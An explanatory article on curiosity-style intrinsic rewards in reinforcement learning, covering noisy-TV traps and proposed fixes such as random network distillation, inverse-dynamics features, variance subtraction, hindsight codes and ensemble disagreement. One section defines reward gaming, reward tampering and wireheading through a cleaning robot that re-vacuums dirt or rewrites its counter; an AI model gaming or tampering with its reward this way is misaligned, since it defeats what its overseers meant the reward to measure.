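# Curiosity rewards that depend on the agent's own learning: noisy-TV traps, wireheading and the proposed repairs

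## Rewards computed from what the agent has learned

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the highest score. The score usually comes from a task, for example as points in a video game or a penalty when a robot falls over. Since the early 1990s, researchers have also built programs that compute part of their own score from how badly they predicted what happened next, how much their predictions have improved, or how much influence their actions have. Researchers call these self-generated scores intrinsic rewards, or more loosely curiosity rewards. They lead a program to explore where the task gives it no guidance, but they can also keep it indefinitely in front of something that teaches it nothing. The standard example is a television showing random noise.

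### Agents, rewards and world models

The learning program is the agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into probabilities of actions. Learning means adjusting the policy so that it brings in more reward over the long run, and most algorithms count later rewards for less than earlier ones. In the standard form, which Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, the agent maximises the expected value of

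r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0 only the next reward counts. With γ close to 1 the agent will give up a good deal now for more later.

Many agents also have a world model, which predicts what the agent will observe after an action. Latyshev and Panov (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the policy learns from reward, while the world model learns from examples, by comparing its predictions with what followed. Intrinsic rewards make the policy's reward depend partly on what the world model has learned, and the policy's choices determine which examples the world model gets.

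The simplest way to combine the two kinds of reward is a weighted sum:

total reward = extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward

The extrinsic reward comes from the task, the intrinsic reward is computed by the agent's own machinery, and the designer chooses the weight β. The weight matters because a small intrinsic reward that never stops can be worth more than a large reward for the task. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the task gives a single reward of 5 points a hundred steps from now. The discounted value of that reward is about 1.8. An intrinsic reward that adds 0.1 points at every step forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. An agent that has to choose between them does better with the intrinsic reward unless the designer cuts β to about 18% of its original value or less.

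There is no agreed rule for setting β or for changing it during training. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats how to change it as an open problem. Some designs avoid summing the rewards. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026), Keller, Kutscher and colleagues train one policy on intrinsic reward alone to gather experience, and a separate policy on the task.

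### The learning state

An ordinary reward function takes a state, an action and perhaps the state that follows, and returns a number. It is fixed: the same inputs give the same number on the first visit and on the thousandth. An intrinsic reward generally has a further input, the agent's learning state, meaning the current parameters, beliefs and memory of its internal models. Side by side:

extrinsic: R(s, a, s′)

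intrinsic: R(s, a, s′; Mₜ)

Here s is the state, a the action, s′ the next state and Mₜ the learning state at time t. Latyshev and Panov contrast these rewards with external rewards in the same way. Keller and colleagues use one general formula for all the rewards they test. In it, the reward depends on the learning state through learned features of the situation, the parameters of the network that calculates the reward, and extra storage such as a memory of the current episode.

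A household robot might press a switch and see a lamp come on in the next room. On Monday its world model gives this outcome a probability of 50%. If the robot is rewarded for surprise, commonly measured as −log₂ of the probability the model gave to what happened, it receives 1 bit. By Friday the model gives the outcome a probability of 99%, and the same press earns about 0.014 bits. A task reward for lit lamps would have been the same on both days.

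This fading is deliberate, since it moves the agent on to things it has not yet learned. But it also means that the incentive to explore runs out, which Yuan counts as a practical drawback of the usual methods.

Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, makes a similar point from psychology, where novelty and surprise depend on what an animal already remembers and believes. He doubts that there is a sharp line between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards, because every reward signal in an animal, including the one for food, arises inside its body. He instead places reward signals on a continuum, from those closely tied to survival and reproduction to those whose connection with them is indirect and uncertain. Rewards are easier to sort in engineered agents, because the designer usually codes the task reward and the curiosity reward separately.

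The intrinsic reward becomes a fixed function again if the state includes the agent's learning state, and Barto does split the state into an internal and an external component. But the agent's actions then change an input to its own reward whenever they lead it to learn something.

### Five quantities that designers reward

Keller and colleagues compare 24 intrinsic rewards, and the wider literature has many more. Five quantities cover most of the ground.

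- Prediction error is the distance between what the world model predicted and what the agent then observed. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write it as ‖θₜ(s, a) − s′‖, where θₜ(s, a) is the model's prediction at time t.
- Learning progress is the improvement of the agent's predictions over time. The simplest version measures the error on one observed step, trains the model once on that step, measures the error again and pays the difference.
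- Information gain is the expected change in the agent's beliefs about how the world works, measured as a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard gauge of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If q(h) is the old probability of a hypothesis h and p(h) the new one, a single update scores the sum of p(h) log₂[p(h)/q(h)] over all hypotheses, so going from even odds between two hypotheses to certainty scores 1 bit.
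- Novelty is the rarity of a situation in the agent's own experience. A typical bonus pays 1/√N for the Nth visit, which makes the fourth visit worth half the first.
- Empowerment is the largest amount of information the agent's actions can carry into its later observations. If two buttons reliably produce two different digits on a screen, the agent in front of them has 1 bit of empowerment, whichever button it presses.

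Keller and colleagues sort such rewards into three families: curiosity, entropy and competency. Prediction error, learning progress and information gain belong to the first, novelty mostly to the second and empowerment to the third. Keller and colleagues present the scheme as an organising device, since some algorithms mix the families. Empowerment also differs from the other rewards because it describes how the environment responds to the agent. Latyshev and Panov therefore class it as a signal about the structure of the world, with no direct link to whether the agent is learning. In practice, it can still depend on what the agent has learned, because an agent that does not know the effects of its actions has to estimate its empowerment from a learned model.

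### Noise and ignorance

The best possible forecast of a fair coin is even odds, so every toss carries 1 bit of surprise, however many tosses an agent has seen. The pages of an unread book are just as hard to predict on a first reading, but an agent with enough memory can recite them by the fifth. Statisticians distinguish irreducible noise like the coin's, called aleatoric uncertainty, from reducible ignorance, called epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove. Either can produce a large prediction error, so an agent cannot tell from a single error which kind it has encountered.

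Bhaskara and Wang distinguish the two cases by their noise floor, the error that remains once a world model trained to minimise squared error has learned to predict the average outcome. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the prediction for a fair coin settles at 0.5, and the error is 0.5 on every toss from then on. For the book, the floor is zero. Further learning can remove only the error above the floor, and in their view only that error should earn a reward.

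*Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) describes a room of red and blue boxes. Each red box holds a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and each blue box holds a generator of white noise. An agent rewarded for improving its predictions only has to discover one rule, to open the next red box. If the reward were for prediction error itself, the agent could stay with the blue boxes forever.

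Whether an error counts as noise or ignorance depends partly on the learner. A small network leaves errors that a larger one would remove, and Bhaskara and Wang accept that their floor absorbs some of these along with the true noise. They regard this as an advantage, because a network of limited size has no use for what it cannot learn. In an extreme case, an endless message in a strong cipher is as unpredictable as coin tosses to an agent without the key, while a codebreaker would treat it as text still to be read.

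### From 1991 to deep learning

The modern form of the idea goes back to two 1991 papers. Schmidhuber (1991), in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, proposed rewarding an agent whenever its world model made a wrong prediction. As the model improved in some part of the environment, the reward there would dwindle and the agent would turn elsewhere, which is the boredom of the title. The proposal needed no separate exploration mechanism. As Barto stresses, the same algorithm that learns to reach ordinary goals can pursue this reward just as well, because it works the same way wherever the reward comes from.

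*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) described the flaw within the year, observing that an agent of this kind will concentrate on the unpredictable parts of a partly random environment. The paper defines curiosity as "the desire to improve a predictor of the reactions of an environment" and changes the reward to match. A second module learns how reliable the world model's predictions are, and the agent earns reward for changes in that reliability, added to any external reward. In a test that was small by later standards, with 100 states and a mix of random and deterministic reactions, the model's error on the deterministic ones fell up to ten times faster than under random search.

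Interest in intrinsic rewards revived after deep neural networks took over reinforcement learning, largely because task rewards are often sparse. Barto notes that in many problems the agent gets a nonzero reward only after a long sequence of actions. If a game gives a reward only after twenty correct choices in a row, each from four buttons, an agent that presses at random succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. Until its first success it receives only zeros, which give the policy nothing to improve on. A reward for surprise or novelty gives it something to learn from at the first step. Yuan recommends intrinsic rewards for environments where task rewards are rare or missing.

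*World Discovery Models* (Azar, Piot and colleagues, 2019) surveyed the implementations of the preceding few years and found that most rewarded prediction error, the oldest of the five quantities, even though this was known to attract agents to noise. In more recent work, Keller and colleagues let agents explore on intrinsic reward alone, then judge each reward by how well the resulting world model supports tasks the agents meet only afterwards.

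### Words for rewards that go wrong

A curiosity trap is any situation in which an intrinsic reward keeps the agent where it learns little or nothing useful. The best-known case is the noisy TV, and the name now covers any source of endless unpredictable observations that keeps rewarding a curious agent but teaches it nothing.

The other terms come from research on AI safety. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point for every piece of dirt that its sensor registers on the way into the bag. If the robot empties the bag on the floor and vacuums up the same dirt again, that is reward gaming, which means exploiting a flaw in the reward function while leaving the reward process intact. The sensor and the counter work as designed, but the floor is no cleaner. If the robot rewrites the counter or feeds the sensor a false signal, that is reward tampering, which means changing the process that computes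 the reward or its inputs.

Wireheading means raising the reward signal by taking over what produces it, without achieving what the signal was meant to measure. The word recalls experiments of the 1950s, which Barto cites, in which animals worked eagerly for electrical stimulation of the brain although they were not deprived of anything. Wireheading overlaps with tampering, but tampering that brings the agent no extra reward is not wireheading. A delusion box is a hypothetical device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations before it receives them. Theorists use it to ask which kinds of agent would choose to receive invented data. An embedded agent is part of the environment it acts on, so its actions can affect its own workings. Unlike the textbook agent, which exchanges actions and observations with a world outside it, the robot is embedded, since its counter sits in the same room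 as the dirt.

These words fit the robot easily because its sensor and counter don't depend on what it learns. A curious agent's reward process includes its world model, which is supposed to change with every observation, so it is much less clear what leaving the reward process intact would mean.

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) give an example of this difficulty in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*. A machine has an alarm that may ring one day. At the start, the agent picks one of two permanent modes. The first reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves the display off. The second doesn't reveal this, but keeps the display running with digits and colours generated by a random rule the agent already knows. Viteri et al. prove that if the reward is surprise, every optimal policy picks the second mode for any discount factor strictly between 0 and 1.

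The agent in this example knows the rule from the start, so it has not mistaken the display for something it could learn about. Trained agents seldom know this much, and many may be unable to tell random outcomes from something they could learn. Better estimates of ignorance would help those agents, but not one that already does exactly what its reward function rewards. A curious agent that gets stuck may therefore have mismeasured its own ignorance, or it may have found a way to satisfy its objective without doing what the objective was for.

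## How prediction-error curiosity works and why noise traps it

Prediction error takes the least computation of the five quantities, because an agent that trains a world model has to calculate it anyway. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) used it as the only reward for agents in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari video games. One iteration of the training loop runs as follows.

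1. The agent observes xₜ, and its policy picks an action aₜ.
2. The world model f predicts the features of the next observation. Features, written φ(x), are a list of numbers that summarises an observation. In the simplest case they are the pixels themselves.
3. The environment returns the next observation, xₜ₊₁.
4. The agent's machinery computes the error and pays it out as the reward, rₜ = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖².
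5. The world model trains on what happened, which makes the same error smaller next time.
6. The policy trains on the reward, which makes actions that led to large errors more likely.

The squared error in step 4 stands in for surprise. If the world model's prediction is the centre of a bell curve of fixed width σ, the surprise −log p equals the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant, so the two rise and fall together. In practice the agent trains after a batch of actions rather than after each one. Burda and colleagues typically ran 128 copies of a game in parallel for 128 steps each, then trained on all 16,384 steps.

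Steps 5 and 6 work against each other, because training the world model reduces the prediction error that training the policy tries to increase. Burda and colleagues call this relation adversarial. Where everything is learnable, the agent explores as Schmidhuber intended in 1991, moving on from each place as the reward there fades.

Prediction-error curiosity worked better than Burda and colleagues expected. Their agents never received the game score as a reward, yet the best version outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Super Mario Bros., an agent discovered 11 levels. The agents also learned to avoid dying, although nothing penalised death directly. Dying sent them back to the start of the game, which their world models already predicted well, so they earned little reward there.

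The process can stall if the world model learns too quickly. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) used curiosity to train an agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros. and then tested it on the third. Its mean distance score was about 319 with no further training, but fell to about 98 after further training on curiosity alone. The agent could not get past a difficult stretch and had little left to learn in the part it could reach, so its reward dropped almost to zero and its policy slowly degenerated. Noise causes the opposite failure, because the world model never learns to predict it.

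### A room and a television

Suppose an agent can spend each step either in a room of unfamiliar but unchanging objects or in front of a television showing static. In the room, the world model's error halves on each visit. At the television, the error stays at about 0.3 per visit because the model has already reached the noise floor.

| Visit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
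| Reward in the room | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Reward at the television | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Room, running total | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 1.94 | 1.97 | 1.98 |
| Television, running total | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

On the third visit and every later one, the television gives more reward than the room. The room's total can never exceed 2 points, and the television's total passes 2 points on the seventh visit.

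Adding new rooms helps little unless they are very close to the television. Suppose the agent is at the television, and an unvisited room lies k steps away down a corridor that the world model already predicts perfectly. Walking there, staying for the two visits that give more reward than the television and walking back takes 2k + 2 steps and earns 1.5 points. Over the same time, the television gives 0.3 × (2k + 2) points. Ignoring discounting, the trip is worth making only if k is less than 1.5, so a room two steps away is too far. Even this limit assumes that the agent can predict the new room's reward. A trained policy has learned only from past rewards, and none of them came from a room the agent has never entered.

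While the agent watches static, its world model also gets no new data about the room, so the model's remaining error there stays at 0.25, or rises if the network forgets what it had learned.

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, use a standard decomposition from statistics to show what the reward mixes together:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

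Noise is the spread of the outcomes around their true average. If the same model were trained many times on different samples of experience, bias would be the gap between its average prediction and the true average, and variance would be how much its predictions differed from one another. Variance is the part that more experience reduces, and Mavor-Parker and colleagues hold that a curious agent should look for it. But the agent observes the total of the three, which can be large even when the variance is close to zero, as with the television, whose 0.3 is all noise.

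If the reward is −log p instead of squared error, an agent with a perfect world model still receives, on average, a reward equal to the entropy of each transition, as Burda and colleagues point out, so it will look for the transitions with the highest entropy. A screen of a thousand independent pixels, each equally likely to be black or white, gives an average reward of 1,000 bits per frame, a thousand times as much as the toss of a fair coin.

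### Features that track the agent's actions

Pathak and colleagues set out to remove one kind of noise from this reward. In their example, an agent watches leaves moving in a breeze. Predicting the position of every leaf is nearly impossible, so an agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels would stay curious about the leaves indefinitely, even though the leaves don't affect it. Pathak and colleagues call this an artificial curiosity trap. They note that counting visits to each state fails in the same way.

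"Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction" divides whatever changes an agent's observations into three groups: things the agent controls, things it can't control but that can affect it (such as a vehicle with another driver), and things it can't control that don't affect it (such as moving leaves). The paper argues that a good set of features should cover the first two groups and leave out the third.

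They obtain such features by training a network to guess the agent's actions. An encoder φ turns each observation into 288 numbers. An inverse dynamics model g then receives the features of two successive states and guesses which action came between them:

âₜ = g(φ(sₜ), φ(sₜ₊₁))

A second model, f, works forwards. It predicts the next features from the current features and the action, and its error is the reward:

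rₜ = (η/2) ‖f(φ(sₜ), aₜ) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

Here η only sets the scale. Training reduces the errors of both models together, with a weight of 0.8 on the inverse model and 0.2 on the forward one. Without the inverse model, the encoder could bring the forward model's error to zero by outputting the same numbers for every observation. The inverse model is needed to prevent this, because constant features would be useless for guessing actions.

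The position of the leaves does not help to tell a left turn from a right turn, so training does not push the encoder to represent them. If the features leave them out, the forward model does not have to predict them, and the agent gets no reward from them. The argument is weaker for the second group. Another driver's vehicle may run the agent over, but its position seldom reveals what the agent just did. Burda and colleagues list as a possible drawback of the method that the features may omit important things the agent cannot immediately affect.

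Pathak and colleagues tested the design in VizDoom, a research platform built on the video game Doom. The agent's only task reward was for finding a vest in a map of nine rooms, at least 270 steps from its starting point. They then replaced 40% of the image with white noise. The agent with inverse-dynamics features still achieved a perfect score. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels did much worse than it had with a clean image, when it solved the task.

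The result is good evidence that the features filter out noise that the agent's actions don't affect. But the noise filled the same part of the image everywhere in the maze, so it could mask the useful part of the reward but couldn't keep the agent in one spot as a television would.

### The maze with a television

The *Large-Scale Study* compared several kinds of features, including a much simpler one. Burda and colleagues wanted features that are compact, leave out nothing important, and stay the same during training. Raw pixels meet the last two conditions but aren't compact. Inverse-dynamics features are compact, but they change as the encoder learns.

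To get random features, the designer freezes an untrained image-processing network at its random initial weights and uses its output, 512 numbers in this study, as φ. The reward is calculated as in step 4 of the loop, using this φ. Because φ is fixed, the world model has a stable target.

Burda and colleagues did not design random features to remove any particular kind of noise. A compact summary may lose some irrelevant detail, but a frozen random network cannot learn which details are irrelevant, so leaves and static can still affect the features. Agents using random features did well anyway, outscoring random play in 70% of the Atari games, compared with 75% for agents using inverse-dynamics features. Predicting pixels worked badly everywhere. Features from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images, worked well but were somewhat unstable, and Burda and colleagues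 continued with only the random and inverse-dynamics features.

They saw no noisy-TV effect in these games, so they built an environment to produce one, a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms made with the Unity game engine. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received a task reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. It could step forward, turn 15 degrees to either side or do nothing. Agents with only the task reward never found the goal, while agents that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

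Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the television to a random channel. This drastically slowed learning for agents with random features and for agents with inverse-dynamics features. In long enough runs, some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently. Burda and colleagues do not explain why, but these agents may have stumbled on the goal often enough for the task reward to outweigh the curiosity reward from the television. Unless otherwise noted, the study's curves average three runs, which is too few to estimate how often agents escape the trap.

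Inverse-dynamics features did well against white noise but failed here because the agent had a remote control. A new picture on the screen is the clearest evidence that the agent has just changed the channel, so training an encoder to guess actions encourages it to register the picture. The forward model still cannot predict which picture comes next. The agent controls when the screen changes but not which picture appears, and the division into three groups has no separate category for this case. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes action-triggered noise from state noise, which is present whatever the agent does. Inverse-dynamics features protect only against state noise.

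### Traps without randomness

A deterministic environment can also trap an agent. Burda and colleagues warn that a poor learning algorithm, too limited a class of models or partial observability can cause the same problem.

Partial observability means that the agent's observations leave out something that affects what happens next. Suppose a door opens only while a switch in another room is on. The door always follows this rule, but an agent that sees only the door finds it open on some visits and shut on others, with no pattern it can use. Burda and colleagues gave their agents the last four frames of a game instead of one, partly to reduce this problem. Four frames can show which way a ball is moving, but not a switch that the agent passed a minute ago.

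Prediction error can also persist because the network is too small to learn a pattern, or because its learning algorithm fails to find weights that would work. In either case the error can level off at 0.3, as it does in front of the television, and the agent receives the same reward.

A longer memory would help with the door, a larger network would help with the complicated pattern, and better training would help with the poor algorithm, but none of these would help with static. An environment with no randomness could still trap the agent if part of it is too complicated for the agent's model.

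### Random network distillation

In a second paper of the same year, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, turned this warning into a design. They list four reasons why a prediction can be wrong:

- The model has seen too few similar examples.
- The thing it predicts is random.
- The model lacks necessary information or is too limited.
- Training has failed to find the best prediction the model could make.

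Prediction error can be high because the agent has seen few similar situations, because the outcome is random, or because the model lacks the information or capacity to predict it. Only the first cause means that the situation is new to the agent. Random network distillation is meant to remove the other two by having the agent predict the output of a fixed, randomly initialized network instead of the next observation.

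The method uses two networks. The target network f has random weights that never change. The predictor network f̂ has trainable weights θ. Both receive the observation that the agent has just made, and the reward is the distance between their outputs:

iₜ = ‖f̂(xₜ₊₁; θ) − f(xₜ₊₁)‖²

The predictor learns to copy the target's output for the current observation, so it doesn't have to forecast anything. The target is not random, because the same image always has the same correct answer. The image also contains all the information needed to compute that answer, and the designer can choose a predictor that is able to represent the target network. The method was therefore meant to ignore all unpredictable changes, whether or not the agent triggers them. The fourth source of error remains, because a predictor that trains badly will keep making errors it could have eliminated.

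Burda and colleagues used images of handwritten digits to check that the remaining error measures novelty. They trained the predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, then measured its error on fresh examples of that other digit. The more examples of it the predictor had seen, the smaller the error. The method would fail if the predictor learned to copy the target perfectly, because it would then make no errors even in places the agent had never visited, and the incentive to explore would vanish. In this test, ordinary training did not generalise that far.

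How well random network distillation resists noise should depend on how many different pictures the noise can produce. If a screen shows heads or tails at random, a world model never learns to predict the next toss, but the distillation predictor only has to learn the fixed random network's outputs for two pictures. After enough tosses, the reward is close to zero. Static is harder because even a screen of 100 black or white pixels can show about 10³⁰ different pictures, so nearly every frame is new to the predictor. The reward then fades only if training on some frames of static reduces the error on others.

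The main test was on difficult Atari games, above all *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent must collect keys and cross many rooms for rare rewards. For comparison, Burda and colleagues changed only the prediction task, using the random-feature design from the maze study, in which the network predicts random features of the next observation from the current observation and the action. The agent with this design had a final mean score of 400 in *Montezuma's Revenge*, against 8,152 for random network distillation and 2,497 for an agent with no curiosity reward. In *Private Eye* the scores were 33, 8,666 and 105, in the same order. The two kinds of curiosity scored about the same in *Venture*, and neither scored any points in *Pitfall!*.

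Forward prediction did worse in *Montezuma's Revenge* than no curiosity. Burda and colleagues found the reason by watching the agent, which kept moving back and forth between two rooms. The game itself is largely deterministic, but the experiment added randomness through sticky actions, where the controller sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. This is a standard precaution against memorised play. At the edge of a room, the agent could not predict whether its next step would take it across, so the prediction error there never went away. The agent could return to the doorway for more unpredictable outcomes, just as it could use a remote control to keep changing the picture on a noisy TV.

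Once an agent trained with random network distillation had collected the points it could reliably get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that these moments may have stayed rare in its experience because they are dangerous and hard to reach, which would keep its prediction error on them high.

Random network distillation can suffer from the noisy-TV problem, according to *URLB* (2021), a benchmark for agents that train without task rewards, and later tests confirmed this. OpenAI's blog post announcing the method, *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, overstated its case when it claimed that the design makes it immune. In September 2025, Hou and colleagues still described robust exploration in the presence of noisy TVs as an open problem. They write that most methods for distinguishing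 noise from what the agent hasn't yet learned need either strong assumptions about the environment or a great deal of data before they can filter the noise out, so noise dominates early exploration.

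## The view that the agent mistakes noise for ignorance

Many researchers in deep reinforcement learning treat curiosity traps as a measurement problem. They think an agent should seek out whatever it doesn't know but could learn, and that prediction error measures this badly. They expect that with a better measure, the same agent, trained by the same algorithm, would leave the noisy television and go back to exploring.

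The case depends on how the reward behaves after much experience. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023) sets out two properties that a sound reward should have. It should never be smaller than the distance between the environment's true dynamics and the agent's model of them, so that the agent doesn't overlook anything it has yet to learn. It should also shrink to zero as that distance does. Surprise has the first property but not the second, because in a random environment it falls only to the entropy of the outcomes.

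This lets the view account for the alarm machine, where the agent chose a random display whose rule it already knew. Surprise was a poor measure of that agent's ignorance. If only reducible ignorance were rewarded, the agent would get a reward for finding out about the alarm but not for watching the display.

The agent's ignorance is hard to measure. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022) write in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* that estimating it directly from high-dimensional data, such as images, is an unsolved problem. They instead estimate the noise and subtract it from the total prediction error.

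### Subtracting the predicted noise

Their world model has two outputs. One predicts the next observation, and the other predicts how widely the actual observations will scatter around that prediction. The reward is the squared error minus the predicted scatter:

r = ‖s′ − μ̂‖² − ηv̂

Here μ̂ is the predicted observation, v̂ is the predicted variance summed over all parts of the observation, and η is a weight the designer sets, usually to 1 or 2.

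The network has no labels for which outcomes are random, so it has to learn v̂ from its own errors. For each part of the observation, training minimises

error²/v̂ + λ log v̂

The first term penalises a small predicted variance where the errors are large, and the second penalises a large predicted variance where they are small. If the squared error at some spot averages e² and has stopped falling, the sum is smallest when v̂ equals e²/λ. With λ and η both set to 1, the predicted variance then cancels the average squared error, so the reward averages zero.

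In the two-room example, the error at the television is always 0.3, so v̂ should settle at 0.3 and the reward at zero. The agent would then gain more by walking to any new room than by staying at the television, however long the corridor. But the agent needs several visits to learn v̂, and errors in the room of unfamiliar objects also affect it. Suppose v̂ starts at zero in both places and moves halfway towards the latest squared error after each visit.

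| Visit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television, squared error | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Television, predicted variance | 0 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.263 |
| Television, reward | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.038 |
| Room, squared error | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Room, predicted variance | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Room, reward | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The television's total can no longer exceed 0.6, so it cannot hold the agent forever. But the room gives no reward on the second visit and a penalty on the third, although the agent still has something to learn there, because the predicted variance includes errors that came from ignorance. If v̂ updated more slowly, the room would lose less reward, but the television would stay attractive for longer.

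Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a clean separation between noise and ignorance. They add that variance estimates are less reliable on data unlike the training data, which is a serious weakness in a method meant to guide agents into unfamiliar places.

In their experiments, the method's resistance to noise depended heavily on λ. In MiniGrid, a family of simple grid worlds with rooms and doors, they gave the agent an action whose only effect was to fill about half of its next observation with random numbers. An agent with ordinary prediction-error curiosity visited far fewer states once this action was available. With λ at 0.1, the agent that subtracted the predicted variance found 100 new states without the noise and 92 with it. With λ at 1, it found 85 without the noise and 5 with it.

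In theory, setting λ = 1 makes the predicted variance correct. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that the sparse observations in MiniGrid made the network predict too little variance, so they lowered λ to a value that in theory makes the prediction ten times too large. They also limited the reward to between 0 and 1 to compensate for possible overestimates. The designer therefore has to find out by trial how far the noise estimate will fall short. Mavor-Parker and colleagues leave estimating λ from the agent's own experience for further work.

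In Super Mario Bros., the corresponding action replaced the next frame with random photographs. At the chosen settings, the photographs did not hurt the agent, whose furthest distance was 616 without them and 715 with them. Setting λ to 10, which makes the network predict variance less readily, gave the best distance of any tested setting without photographs (1,092) and the worst with them (451). Random network distillation and inverse-dynamics features did better than variance subtraction without photographs, but both failed once the agent could call them up.

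### Explaining an outcome after the fact

Jarrett and colleagues avoid estimating the amount of noise. In their example, a player bets that a hidden die will show 6, and loses. A player who knows the rules could not have predicted the loss, but can work out afterwards that the die must have shown a number from 1 to 5, in which case the rules require a loss. A player who didn't know the rules could not make sense of the loss even afterwards. How well a player can make sense of an outcome in hindsight is therefore a better test of understanding than how well the player predicted it.

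The method uses three networks alongside the usual machinery of curiosity:

1. After each step, a generator looks at the old state, the action and the new state, and produces a list of numbers z, the hindsight code.
2. A reconstructor receives the old state, the action and z, and tries to reproduce the new state.
3. A critic estimates how much z reveals about the old state and the action.

The reward combines the last two results:

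r = c × reconstruction error + information that z carries about the state and action

where c is a weight. The second term is necessary because the generator could otherwise copy the whole new state into z. Reconstruction would then be perfect everywhere, and the agent would have no reason to explore. Training reduces both terms, so z should end up holding what the state and action cannot predict, and nothing else.

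At the television, z can carry the static. The static doesn't depend on what the agent saw or did before, so the second term stays at zero, and the first term falls to zero once the networks have learned to pass the picture along. In the room, each action always leads to the same view. If z copied that view, it would reveal where the agent had been standing, which the second term penalises. The agent therefore keeps earning a reward in the room until the reconstructor has learned it.

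Jarrett and colleagues prove that this reward has both properties they require, provided c is large enough and the networks can represent the true dynamics. Trained networks only come close to this ideal. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the reconstruction error became very small but did not reach zero, and z still contained some predictable information.

Their baseline was BYOL-Explore, a curiosity agent that predicts its own learned features of future observations. In a small maze, they gave the agent a 5-by-5 view of its surroundings and covered that view with random pixels whenever it chose to do nothing. BYOL-Explore chose to do nothing from then on. The version with hindsight explored as well with the noise as without it, while random network distillation did much worse with it.

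The Atari game *Bank Heist* also contains a trap, which Mavor-Parker and colleagues had noticed in videos of an inverse-dynamics agent. The player drives through mazes robbing banks, and the banks move to random places whenever the car enters or leaves a maze. The agent drove in and out indefinitely, dropping dynamite that explodes at unpredictable times. BYOL-Explore made almost no progress in this game either. After 1.2 million training steps, the hindsight agent scored about 2,000 points on intrinsic reward alone, and almost 20,000 when it also received the game score as a reward.

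The most demanding test was *Montezuma's Revenge* with sticky actions, the same kind of randomness that had held a prediction-error agent in a doorway. With no game score as a guide, BYOL-Explore barely explored, while the hindsight agent found most of the rooms. Sticky actions still reduced the number of rooms the hindsight agent found by about 25% and its score by about 75%. Jarrett and colleagues attribute this to the game being harder to play, because a repeated move can kill the character. Their explanation is plausible, since an agent caught in a trap would not have kept finding new rooms. Each curve comes from three runs. Hindsight also helped in most of the ten hard games in a wider comparison, but that comparison has only one run per game.

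### Disagreement between models

An older idea from statistics is to train several models and see where they differ. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, train five world models at once. Each starts from different random weights and learns from a different random sample of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

r = average over the models of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

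where fᵢ is the prediction of model i and f̄ is the average of all five. The next observation does not appear in this formula, so noise can affect the reward only through what the models have learned. The agent can also calculate the reward before it acts.

When trained on static, all five models learn to predict the average frame, just as a model of a fair coin learns to predict a 0.5 chance of heads. Their predictions are wrong on every frame, but they converge, so their variance approaches zero. The models have no data from an unvisited room, so their different starting weights lead to different predictions there.

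The averages take time to converge. If each model has learned from n frames of static with a noise variance of 0.3, the variance between their averages is about 0.3/n. In the two-room example, the television would then give 0.3 on the first visit, 0.15 on the second and 0.003 on the hundredth. If a new room still gives 1 and then 0.5, an agent that has watched the television a hundred times would find it worthwhile to walk almost 250 steps to that room. With prediction error, even two steps were too many. But if the variance of the static were a hundred times larger, the television's reward would start at 30 and take thirty visits to fall to the level of a new room, so noise can dominate early exploration even when its reward eventually fades.

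Disagreement may also help when the environment is deterministic but the agent's model is too weak to predict it. Pathak and colleagues give the example of a robot arm playing with a bunch of keys, whose movements are extremely hard to predict. The reward disappears if all five models settle on the same poor prediction, but remains if they settle on different ones.

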